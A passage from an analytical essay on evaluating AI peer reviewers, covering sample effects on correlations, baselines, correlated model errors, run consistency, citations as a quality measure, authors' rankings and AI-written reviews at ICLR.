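The model's correlation rises for a similar reason. An error big enough to put a paper rated 5.2 above one rated 5.8 is usually too small to put a paper rated 2 above one rated 9. With Elo, the model ordered 64.5% of all pairs in the sample the same way as the reviewers, but more than 75% of pairs whose ratings were at least 4 points apart.

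A standard correction for the sample's wider spread predicts that a correlation of 0.20 across the conference would rise to about 0.36 in the sample. The observed correlation was 0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.54, so the wider spread could explain the whole increase. However, the 0.42 comes from one run, while the conference figure averages three. Averaging three runs on the sample gave 0.46, which suggests that something else also raised the correlation.

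Dividing by the noise ceiling does not make the two results comparable. The machine reaches 25% of the ceiling across the conference (0.204/0.815) and 44% in the sample (0.422/0.951). The division corrects for noise in the human ratings but not for the machine's own errors, which also matter less when the papers are further apart.

Kappa for Elo fell by more than two thirds between the two sets because far more papers were near the cut-off. The acceptance rate doesn't explain the fall, since the share of papers rated 6 or higher was almost the same in both sets, at 39.7% and 40.5%.

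Other tests have milder versions of this problem. Georgantas's sample of 300 ICLR 2026 papers had one oral for every two posters, while the conference had about one for every 23. AIPR's rank correlation of 0.52 would therefore probably be lower on a random sample of that year's papers. The 0.60 that Fichtl and colleagues found for GPT-5 comes from a random sample, so it isn't inflated in this way.

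An evenly spread sample can still show, with little effort, whether a model can recognise very good and very bad papers. To predict how the model would perform at a conference, testers need a sample that resembles the conference's submissions, as Huang and Zhou recommend.

Huang and Zhou's results are a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-4o mini was already old by 2026, and it read only titles and abstracts. The two other models tested on the small sample, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, also read only abstracts and mostly did worse. Adding a model-written summary of the paper to the abstract lowered the correlations, but Huang and Zhou say their summaries lost information, so full papers might still help. The effects of the cut-off and the spread would apply to a newer model too, because they follow from how the measures work.

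### Baselines for a fair comparison

Each measure needs its own baseline, calculated on the same papers as the automated reviewer's result. The figures below are for ICLR 2025. For accuracy, a mean rating below 6 counts as a rejection.

| Measure | Baseline | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Held-out reviewer against the mean of the others | 0.445 |
| Squared error against the mean rating | Constant guess | about 1.35 |
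| Accuracy | Always reject | 59.5% |

The held-out reviewer shows how well one human would do, but the value depends on the sample. It was 0.504 for the ICLR 2024 papers in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* and 0.475 for its NeurIPS 2024 papers. Comparing figures from different samples can be badly misleading. On the whole conference, GPT-4o mini reached only 0.20, against 0.445 for the human. It reached 0.42 on the evenly spread papers, and comparing that with the human's whole-conference figure makes the model look almost as good as the human.

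Comparing a machine's error with that of a constant guess shows whether a low error reflects any knowledge of the papers. If the machine's scores are too high or too spread out, testers can first correct them with a linear formula fitted on separate papers. The lowest squared error the machine can then reach is t²(1 − r²), where t² is the constant guess's squared error and r is the correlation between the machine's scores and the averaged reviewer scores. For DeepReviewer, treating its rank correlation of 0.40 as r, that would be about 1.13, a small improvement of 16% over the constant guess.

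The equivalent baseline for accuracy is rejecting every paper, which would be right on 59.5% of the ICLR 2025 papers. GPT-4o mini's direct rating was right on only 57.7%, even with its cut-off reset.

DeepReviewer's results show how much the baseline of always rejecting papers can change from one year to the next. On the 2024 papers tested by Zhu and colleagues, DeepReviewer's verdicts were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for always rejecting. On the 2025 papers its accuracy was higher, at 68.8%, but ICLR had accepted a smaller share of them, so always rejecting would have scored 68.9%. DeepReviewer's advantage over the baseline had disappeared, even though its rank correlation had risen from 0.36 to 0.40.

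## Whether machine errors cancel out as human errors do

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next, so an automated reviewer can match individual humans on every metric and still be less useful than a human on a panel. Suppose reviewers' shared judgement of a paper is a 6. Four humans give it 4, 5, 7 and 8, and four language models give it 7, 7, 8 and 8. In both groups, scores are off by 1.5 points on average. But the humans' mean is 6, while the models' mean is 7.5, which is still off by 1.5.

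If the models were 1.5 points too generous to every paper, a tester could subtract 1.5. That doesn't work if the size of the error depends on the paper, for instance if all the models overrate confident prose and underrate work that departs from its field's conventions. Such models would agree with each other and be wrong about the same papers.

### How correlated errors limit an average

Let each of k scores have an error with variance σ², and let the errors of any two scores correlate at c. The sum of the errors then has a variance of kσ² + k(k − 1)cσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean's error:

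σ² × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the variance of the average error is σ² × 1.7/8, or about 0.21σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it is σ² × 4.5/8, or about 0.56σ².

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean of eight | Independent reviewers with the same error | The most that any number of reviewers could equal |
|---|---|---|---|
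| 0 | 0.125σ² | 8 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.21σ² | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.56σ² | 1.8 | 2 |

The third column is k / (1 + (k − 1)c). As k grows, the variance falls towards cσ² but never below it, so even a thousand reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are no better than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to nine language models on a different task, judging how one text relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of the 51, the models reported a contradiction where there was none.

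### Eight models and fewer than three humans

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for peer review. They ran up to eight language models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025 and compared the results with the human record at each stage, from the first reviews to the area chair's decision. The models came from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026).

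A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did, the standard developers of automated reviewers often set. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

A rough calculation from the formula shows that these two findings are consistent. Suppose each model is as accurate as one human. For eight models to be worth 2.4 to 3.0 humans, the models' errors must correlate at 0.24 to 0.33 if human errors are independent, at 0.31 to 0.40 if human errors correlate at 0.1, and at 0.39 to 0.47 if human errors correlate at 0.2. In the last two cases, the correlation between models' errors is about two to four times that between humans' errors, as Wei and colleagues found.

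Adding more models of the same kind would help little. With a correlation of 0.33 between the models' errors and none between the humans' errors, the average of eight models is as accurate as the average of 2.4 humans, and the average of an unlimited number of models would be as accurate as that of 3.0 humans.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts the cost of its 23,652 machine reviews at about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each, so eight would cost less than 50 cents. Defenders of automated review can argue that this is a low price even for the equivalent of 2.4 reviewers. It is a good reason to add one model to a human panel, but a weaker reason to add eight. If machine and human errors are independent of each other, three humans and one model are worth four humans. Adding the other seven models raises this only to 5.4, and only if the conference gives the eight models a combined weight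 of 2.4 reviewers. A plain average would count eight machine scores and three human ones equally, so the models' shared errors would dominate the result.

### Attempts to make the models more independent

Wei and colleagues' panel already used models from different companies, which seems the obvious remedy. The researchers tried six more remedies, including diversifying the models further, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

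Earlier work on other tasks gives a reason to expect language models to make similar errors. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. If a conference picks the best model from each company, the models' errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

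A small test on prize-winning papers points the same way. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 rate papers that had won awards at major conferences from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), leaving out any that a model recognised. The models gave a 1 or a 2 to 80%, 90%, 38% and 58% of the papers they reviewed, respectively. Of the 12 papers that all four reviewed, six got these low ratings from every model, well above the two or so expected if the ratings were independent. Twelve papers is a very small sample, and an award is also a human verdict that may be wrong.

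Discussion between the models didn't help either. Newsroom America reports that when models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ones. Human panels have a similar problem. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between separate committees. But human reviewers' errors are less correlated to begin with, so averaging their scores cancels more of the error even before any discussion.

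Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the human reviews had influenced the real decisions. The unanimous cases are still a concern, because an area chair who looks closely only at papers with split verdicts would miss them.

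### Pooling criticisms instead of scores

Combining reviews works better when the aim is to find faults. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93.

If only one system notices a fault, a pooled list of criticisms still includes it, whereas an average gives that system's score no more weight than the others'. If one of eight systems finds a fatal flaw and lowers its score by 4 points, the panel's mean falls by only half a point. However, a pooled list also includes every system's false alarms, a drawback Litvak did not measure.

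Pooling the criticisms of several systems doesn't recover the faults that all of them miss. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Wei and colleagues' eight models together missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. That measure excludes valid criticisms that only the models made, so it doesn't show whether a panel of models or a panel of humans finds more faults overall. It does show that human reviewers would still add a good deal to the models' list.

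### Disagreement among humans can look like shared error

These comparisons measure error as the difference from the human verdict, and noise in that verdict can by itself make machine errors look correlated. Suppose two models make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and the mean human rating used as the target has noise with a variance of 0.5. Both models' measured errors then include the same noise, so they correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33.

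*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this problem in tests of models that grade text. Three language models repeated the confident mistakes of a separate judging model in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. But the human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable answers. The 12 medical items are stronger evidence because the physicians who rated them were unanimous. On those items, the language models repeated the mistake in at least 30 of 36 verdicts.

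Noise in the target is less of a concern for the finding that machine errors are two to four times as correlated as human errors, because it would also raise the correlation between human errors. It is harder to rule out that the models agree because they notice something real that most human reviewers miss, which a test against mean ratings would count as a shared error. This surely happens sometimes, since the scientists who rated criticisms for the Nature study judged most of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct.

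### AI reviews at ICLR 2026

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei, Koyejo and Hovy, reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 ICLR 2026 papers. AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15, about as well as human scores correlated with each other (0.14), but AI scores correlated with each other at 0.49.

How much of that 0.49 comes from the quality that human reviewers also see? By the reasoning behind the noise ceiling, one human rating correlates with reviewers' shared judgement at √0.137 = 0.37, so an AI score correlates with it at 0.147/0.37 = 0.40. If two AI reviewers had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate at only 0.40² = 0.16. The rest comes from something the AI reviewers share with each other but not with the humans. It implies a correlation between their errors of

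(0.49 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.39

Eight such reviewers would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it is very rough because it uses only 60 papers and two models, but the result is close to what Wei and colleagues found with a much larger sample.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how similar the written reviews were. They used an OpenAI model to turn each review into an embedding, a vector of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and wording. They then compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

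| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Reviews of different papers should have little in common, so the second row suggests that the models rely on stock criticisms. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of them.

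Embeddings reflect style as well as substance, so two AI reviews can look alike because of their phrasing even if they list different faults. Style probably doesn't explain all of the similarity. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, the gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew. Kim and colleagues, who matched individual criticisms instead of whole texts, also found far more overlap between two AI reviews than between two human ones.

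The third comparison uses real reviews from ICLR 2026, about a fifth of which Pangram's software had labelled as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.710. Baumann and colleagues take this as an example of the downside of a lack of diversity.

The AUC gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because human scores feed into the decisions and so have an advantage over any outside prediction. The AI-written reviews fed into the decisions here too, because reviewers had submitted them as their own, but there were fewer of them. If one review in five is AI-generated and each paper has four reviews, papers with both kinds have on average about 1.4 AI reviews and 2.6 human ones. The human average therefore has less noise and counts for more in the decision.

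A rough simulation estimates the effect of this imbalance. It assumes that all reviewers are equally good, that any two ratings of a paper correlate at 0.18, and that ICLR accepts 39% of the papers that reach a decision (27.4% of all valid submissions). It also makes the decisions random enough to give the human scores their AUC of 0.822. Under these assumptions, the AI scores would have an AUC of about 0.75 just because there are fewer of them. Only the remaining drop, from 0.75 to 0.71, would need another explanation, such as less accurate AI reviews or area chairs who discounted them.

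### A model that repeats itself

A language model can give the same paper a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, because it generates text partly at random. Averaging several runs of one model reduces this random variation but not the errors that the runs share.

| Source of error | More runs of one model | More models |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | shrinks | shrinks |
| A mistake that only one model repeats | stays | shrinks |
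| A mistake that all the models share | stays | stays |

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured variation between runs by having several models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

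Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, although Voss presents the result as a failure of basic reliability. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass for only 57% of papers, since 0.945¹⁰ = 0.57. Current models are evidently much more consistent than a human panel. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100% of papers, whereas the variance estimates for ICLR 2025 imply that two human reviewers of the same paper differ by about 1.5 points on average.

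Automated reviewers' consistency across runs doesn't make them more accurate. When Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o mini rate ICLR 2025 abstracts three times, the reliability of a single run was 0.417, meaning its runs agreed with each other more than two human reviewers did. Yet the average of the three runs had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the mean ratings, less than half that of a held-out human.

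More runs would hardly have closed this gap. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three runs has a reliability of 0.68, so removing all the remaining run-to-run variation would raise the correlation only from 0.204 to 0.204/√0.68, or about 0.25. The rest of the gap exists because the model consistently scores abstracts on qualities that are evidently not the ones the reviewers rewarded in the papers.

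A model can also be consistent because it gives nearly every paper the same rating. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 ICLR 2027 submissions in Guo's main sample. Two ratings drawn at random in those proportions would match 92% of the time. On a separate set of papers with known decisions, the model's ratings separated accepted papers from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Guo also asked the model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. Those estimates had an AUC of 0.66, so they contained some useful information that the ratings did not.

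*Into the Unknown* (2026) found something similar when models graded research by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra gave a submission the same overall grade in all four runs 86.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission passed both of the first two checks under GPT-6 Astra, so its later verdicts were all negative and therefore the same in every run. Claude was slightly more consistent on the individual questions behind the grades.

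A model can be consistent without being accurate, since two consistent models can give conflicting results. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 put 82% of the main sample on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12%, compared with 31% of human reviews. Running each model again moved only one paper across the accept threshold, so more runs of either would have given about the same accept rate.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the two most consistent of six automated reviewers changed their rating of a paper in 5% and 6% of repeats. Over the same 150 papers, one gave an average rating of 8.43 and the other 4.29. Rank correlations between the six ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so some also disagreed about which papers were better, and shifting all their scores to the same average would not have removed that disagreement.

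## Whether review scores track the quality of a paper

A reliable score shows that reviewers share a judgement, but that judgement may not be about quality. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the difference between consistency and correctness with two committees that would agree perfectly, but both be wrong, if they accepted papers for having long reference lists.

Nobody can measure a paper's true quality directly, so researchers compare review scores with something outside the review. Most use citations, which are easy to count and come mainly from people who had no part in reviewing the paper.

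### Citations of the NeurIPS 2014 papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of its 414 accepted papers in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. Because a few papers collect most of the citations, they used log₁₀(1 + citations), so that a rise from 9 to 99 citations counts the same as a rise from 99 to 999. The correlation between this measure and the papers' average calibrated ratings was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so they found no sign of a link.

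They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680. Of those, 427 had appeared at other venues, and the rest were online as preprints or PDFs. The correlation for the traced papers was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Two other scores on the 2014 form predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the overall rating did. The correlation was 0.16 for the two-point impact score and 0.25 for reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. The confidence result fits the suggestion that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which may also be easier to build on. But even confidence accounted for only about 6% of the variation in citations.

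### How selection hides a link

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. But when a conference accepts papers by their ratings, the correlation between ratings and quality will be weaker among the accepted papers even if reviewers judge good and poor papers equally well.

Suppose a conference receives twelve papers, two at each rating from 3 to 8. The expected number of citations is four times a paper's rating, but at each rating, luck gives one paper eight more and the other eight fewer. The papers rated 3 then have 20 and 4 citations, and the papers rated 8 have 40 and 24. The conference accepts the four papers rated 7 or 8.

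| Papers | Correlation between rating and citations |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.65 |
| Eight rejected | 0.49 |
| Four accepted | 0.24 |

Each extra rating point adds four citations in every group, and luck affects citations equally in all of them. The correlation between ratings and citations is lowest among the accepted papers because their ratings differ least, so luck accounts for most of the differences in their citations.

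A similar calculation with bell curves suggests how much selection matters for NeurIPS 2014. If ratings and log citations correlate at 0.30 across all submissions and the conference accepts the top quarter, the correlation should be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The figure for rejected papers matches what Cortes and Lawrence found. For accepted papers they found 0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.15, so the predicted value is at the upper end of that interval. Selection therefore explains a good part of the difference between the two groups, and chance could explain the rest.

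Noise in the ratings also lowers the measured correlation. The noise ceiling from the 2014 experiment was 0.74, so a correlation of 0.30 with the mean ratings would imply a correlation of about 0.4 with reviewers' shared judgement.

### Conflicting results from ICLR

Later studies disagree about how strong the link is. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) divided each ICLR 2020 paper's citations by the number of days it had been online. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* has the largest samples, with 4,920 accepted ICLR papers and 7,801 from NeurIPS. Huang and Zhou checked 126 papers from their evenly spread sample of ICLR 2025 submissions.

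| Papers | All | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | not reported | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | 0.46 | 0.17 (posters) | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2018 to 2023, by year | not reported | 0.12 to 0.19 | not reported |
| NeurIPS 2021 to 2023, by year | not reported | 0.09 to 0.10 | not reported |
| ICLR 2025, 126 papers | 0.568 | 0.430 | 0.408 |

The ICLR 2020 and 2025 figures are rank correlations, and the rejected group for 2020 includes withdrawn papers. Tran and colleagues found correlations close to zero among the 2020 papers chosen for spotlights and talks, but these groups had only 107 and 48 papers, respectively.

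Huang and Zhou conclude from the ICLR 2025 results that reviewers can order papers by eventual impact, even among accepted papers. Several differences between the studies could explain why others found a much weaker relationship between scores and impact.

The first is the spread of the sample. Huang and Zhou's papers are spread evenly across the range of ratings, which raises the correlation. Adjusting 0.568 to the spread of ratings at the whole conference gives about 0.35, assuming the 126 papers are as spread out as the full sample of 232. That is no higher than the 0.46 for all ICLR 2020 submissions. The ratings of the accepted papers in their sample also vary unusually widely, because very high ratings are much more common in the sample than at the conference.

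The separate figures for accepted and rejected papers are also imprecise. They come from 74 and 34 papers, with 95% intervals of about 0.22 to 0.60 and 0.08 to 0.66. In much larger samples, the correlation among accepted papers is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is a safer estimate for an ordinary conference.

The correlation depends little on time since publication. It was 0.18 for ICLR 2018 papers and 0.17 for ICLR 2023 papers, although the older papers had five more years to collect citations. When Huang and Zhou counted citations over 12 months instead of 17, their overall figure changed only from 0.568 to 0.564.

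Missing papers and missing citations can greatly affect the results. Huang and Zhou could match only 163 of their 232 papers to a citation record, and then dropped papers that had no citations or lacked the identifier needed to date them. An earlier attempt with another source had given a correlation of only 0.189. That source had not yet indexed much of the recent work, so it listed 57% of the papers as uncited, compared with 8% in the later data for the same period.

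Rejected papers are especially likely to be missing. Huang (2026) found in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that 71.2% of the papers ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared on arXiv or at another indexed venue. Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 of their rejected papers. If most of these missing papers were weak and uncited, including them would probably strengthen the correlation.

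The ratings may also influence the citations. Readers can see ICLR's ratings when deciding what to read. High ratings also help a paper get accepted or chosen for a talk, which brings it more readers. Tran and colleagues attribute most of their overall correlation of 0.46 to this exposure, because the correlation fell sharply when they looked at posters and rejected papers separately.

Selection alone would have produced much of that fall. If ICLR had chosen posters, spotlights and talks strictly by mean rating, 0.46 would have fallen to about 0.13 among posters and 0.35 among rejected papers, by the bell-curve calculation. Selection is therefore enough to explain the 0.17 for posters, but exposure could explain part of the fall to 0.22 for rejected papers. Public ratings can't explain the difference between the 2020 and 2025 results, since ICLR published ratings in both years.

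### Ratings and disruptive work

A conference may care more about whether a paper changes what researchers work on than about how often they cite it. Huang tested this with a measure of disruption based on 36,113 ICLR submissions and the citations between them. An algorithm follows chains of citations and gives each paper two vectors, one for the work it draws on and one for the work that follows it. The disruption score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is high when the later work goes in a different direction from the earlier work.

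Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between disruption score and mean rating was −0.003. Accepted and rejected papers also had nearly the same average disruption score, at 0.760 and 0.762. Selection can hide a correlation among accepted papers, but it can't explain why the averages of the two groups are nearly the same.

The result depends on how reliable Huang's score is. The score identifies ICLR's most cited papers well, with an AUC of 0.83. But it placed a best-paper winner on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, at only the 26th percentile, because later papers stayed close to the work that paper had built on. It also did no better than chance at identifying papers that a language model had labelled disruptive based on their titles and abstracts. The citation network leaves out citations from papers outside ICLR, and submissions from 2024 and 2025 have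 had little time to influence later work.

Huang's finding is evidence against using a high mean rating, or a machine's prediction of one, as a sign that a paper will redirect its field. Huang doesn't conclude that peer review has failed. A conference may be selecting for rigour, immediate contribution and fit, and a paper with these qualities need not redirect its field.

### What citations leave out

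A weak correlation between review scores and citations may reflect the limits of citations as much as the limits of reviewers. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, citations do not capture a paper's use in industry, its influence on public policy or its value for education. They also depend on how many people work on a topic. When *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* divided ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation with ratings grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

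On its 2014 review form, NeurIPS told reviewers to judge impact separately from the overall rating. The form's examples included technically strong papers that were unlikely to lead to further research, and flawed papers that could open a new direction. A reviewer who followed these instructions would sometimes correctly give a high rating to a paper that few people later cited.

Citations are also weak evidence that a paper is correct, since researchers cite papers to dispute them as well as to build on them. Replications and retractions would test correctness more directly. None of the citation studies above checked whether the papers' results held up, so they show much more about whether ratings predict attention than about whether ratings identify sound work.

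### Whether machine scores add anything to human ones

A machine's scores could predict citations just because they resemble the human ratings. To test for this, Huang and Zhou calculated partial correlations, which measure the link that remains after accounting for a third quantity. If m is the machine's score, c the citation count and h the human rating, the partial correlation is

(r_mc − r_mh × r_hc) / √((1 − r_mh²)(1 − r_hc²))

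GPT-4o mini's Elo scores, which come from comparing abstracts in pairs, correlated at 0.308 with citations and 0.353 with human ratings, and human ratings correlated at 0.568 with citations. The partial correlation is therefore

(0.308 − 0.353 × 0.568) / √((1 − 0.353²)(1 − 0.568²)) = 0.14

which is not statistically significant. The correlation for direct ratings of single abstracts fell from 0.238 to 0.090.

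One method, group rating, kept most of its correlation with citations. In this method, the model reads five titles and abstracts together and scores each from 1 to 10. These scores correlated at only 0.242 with human ratings but 0.380 with citations, and the partial correlation was 0.304 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.46). The result remained significant after correction for the analysis's eighteen tests. Group rating was also the only machine method that predicted citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.33.

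Noise in the human ratings does not explain this. Controlling for a noisy rating can leave some of the reviewers' shared judgement unaccounted for, but correcting for the noise lowers the partial correlation only from 0.30 to about 0.29.

However, the extra information may have little to do with quality. An abstract reveals a paper's topic, and popular topics attract more citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* trained a simple model on the titles and abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the papers' citation rates. Group rating could be picking up the same kind of signal, perhaps because seeing five papers together makes those on popular topics stand out.

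The comparison between methods also favours group rating somewhat, because its scores are averages of three runs while the other methods' scores come from one. In Huang's study of disruption, the same model rated each paper's potential from its title and abstract, and its ratings did worse than chance at identifying the most cited papers (AUC 0.42). Huang and Zhou present the group-rating result as worth testing further, and a sample of 126 papers from one conference can't support a stronger claim.

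### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than reviewers do, but they have a reason to praise them. Asking authors to rank their own submissions partly avoids this problem, because not every paper can come first. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected such rankings from 1,342 authors just after the submission deadline and told them that the answers would not affect decisions.

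Reviewers agreed only slightly with authors' rankings of their own papers. Before the authors responded to the reviews, the papers they ranked highest averaged a rating of 4.80, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. For 42.2% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper received a rating at least as high as the highest-ranked one.

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, then counted the papers' citations over 16 months. They compared each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, and did the same using the reviewers' final scores. Comparing papers by the same author removes most of the effect of the author's fame.

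| Average citations | Author's ranking: highest, lowest | Review score: highest, lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4, 13.8 | 25.6, 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4, 6.4 | 10.0, 9.2 |

In both groups, the papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations as the papers they ranked last. Citations differed less by review score, and those differences were not statistically significant. Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

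For accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper, which received 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a final score of 5, below the scores of the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of any group that includes it. Assuming each group has 280 papers and includes this one only once, removing it would leave a gap between the highest and lowest papers of about 10 citations by author ranking and 11 by review score.

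Among less extreme accepted papers, the authors' rankings also show no advantage over the review scores. Whether papers are grouped by author ranking or by final score, a quarter of the higher group received at least 21 citations, and a quarter of the lower group received at least 15. The comparison also puts the review scores at a disadvantage, because ICML had already used them, but not the authors' rankings, to decide which papers to accept.

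The evidence for authors' rankings is better among rejected papers, where review scores hardly separated the more cited from the less cited. Even there, authors may promote their favorite papers, which would bring those papers more citations regardless of quality. Su and colleagues accounted for self-citations and for how early a preprint appeared, but authors can also promote a paper in talks and online.

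### When co-authors disagree

If each paper had a clear quality that insiders could see, its co-authors should agree about it. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their submissions by scientific contribution. When two people had written the same two papers and neither ranked them as equal, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher in 34% of cases.

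Random rankings would disagree half the time. Two NeurIPS 2021 committees, whose mean ratings correlated at 0.586, would order a random pair of papers differently about 30% of the time if their ratings follow a bell curve. Co-authors therefore seem to agree with each other about as often as two committees do. This comparison may slightly understate how well co-authors agree, since two papers by the same people are probably closer in quality than two random submissions.

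Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who ran the conference that year, also read the result as a sign that merit is difficult to measure. This is a problem for any test that treats the mean rating as an estimate of one true score, and collecting more ratings would not solve it.

Co-authors could disagree about which of their papers is better even if the papers do differ in quality. They may misjudge that quality, or each may value most the paper they contributed to most. They may also define scientific contribution differently, just as reviewers differ in how they weigh originality against soundness. Authors submitted only about a third of the possible rankings, so those who answered may not be typical.

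### Mistakes in the reviews

Another way to check ratings is to test whether the reasons behind them are true. For *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students in AI examine the reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. The students spent 244 hours on 657 points, 514 weaknesses and 143 questions. They counted a weakness as misinformed if it was wrong or rested on a false premise, and a question as misinformed if the paper already answered it.

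By these definitions, 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. The first figure is plausible because it lies between the error rates of the best and the weakest human reviewers in the study of papers from Nature and its sister journals.

Of the two errors, a false weakness is more serious because it can unfairly lower a paper's rating. A reviewer who asks a question that the paper answers may have read carelessly, but the answer may also have been hard to find, which is a fair complaint about clarity. The definitions the students used leave room for judgement, and the students often disagreed when a criticism mixed true and false premises. Ryu and colleagues therefore broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, so that the students could judge them one at a time.

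These error rates can't be converted into an error rate for mean ratings, because a reviewer may list a mistaken weakness that didn't affect the score. Averaging also reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but not of a misreading that the whole panel shares.

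## Whether the target holds once reviewers and authors use AI

The usual test compares an automated reviewer with human reviewers of human-written papers. Many reviewers now use language models to write their reviews, so part of the supposedly human target may be machine-generated. Authors also use them to write papers, so new papers may differ from the older ones on which an automated reviewer did well.

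### AI-written reviews in the ICLR data

Pangram's software labelled 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues tested how well ratings predicted decisions on 14,174 papers. Of these, 8,108 (57%) had at least one review labelled fully AI-generated.

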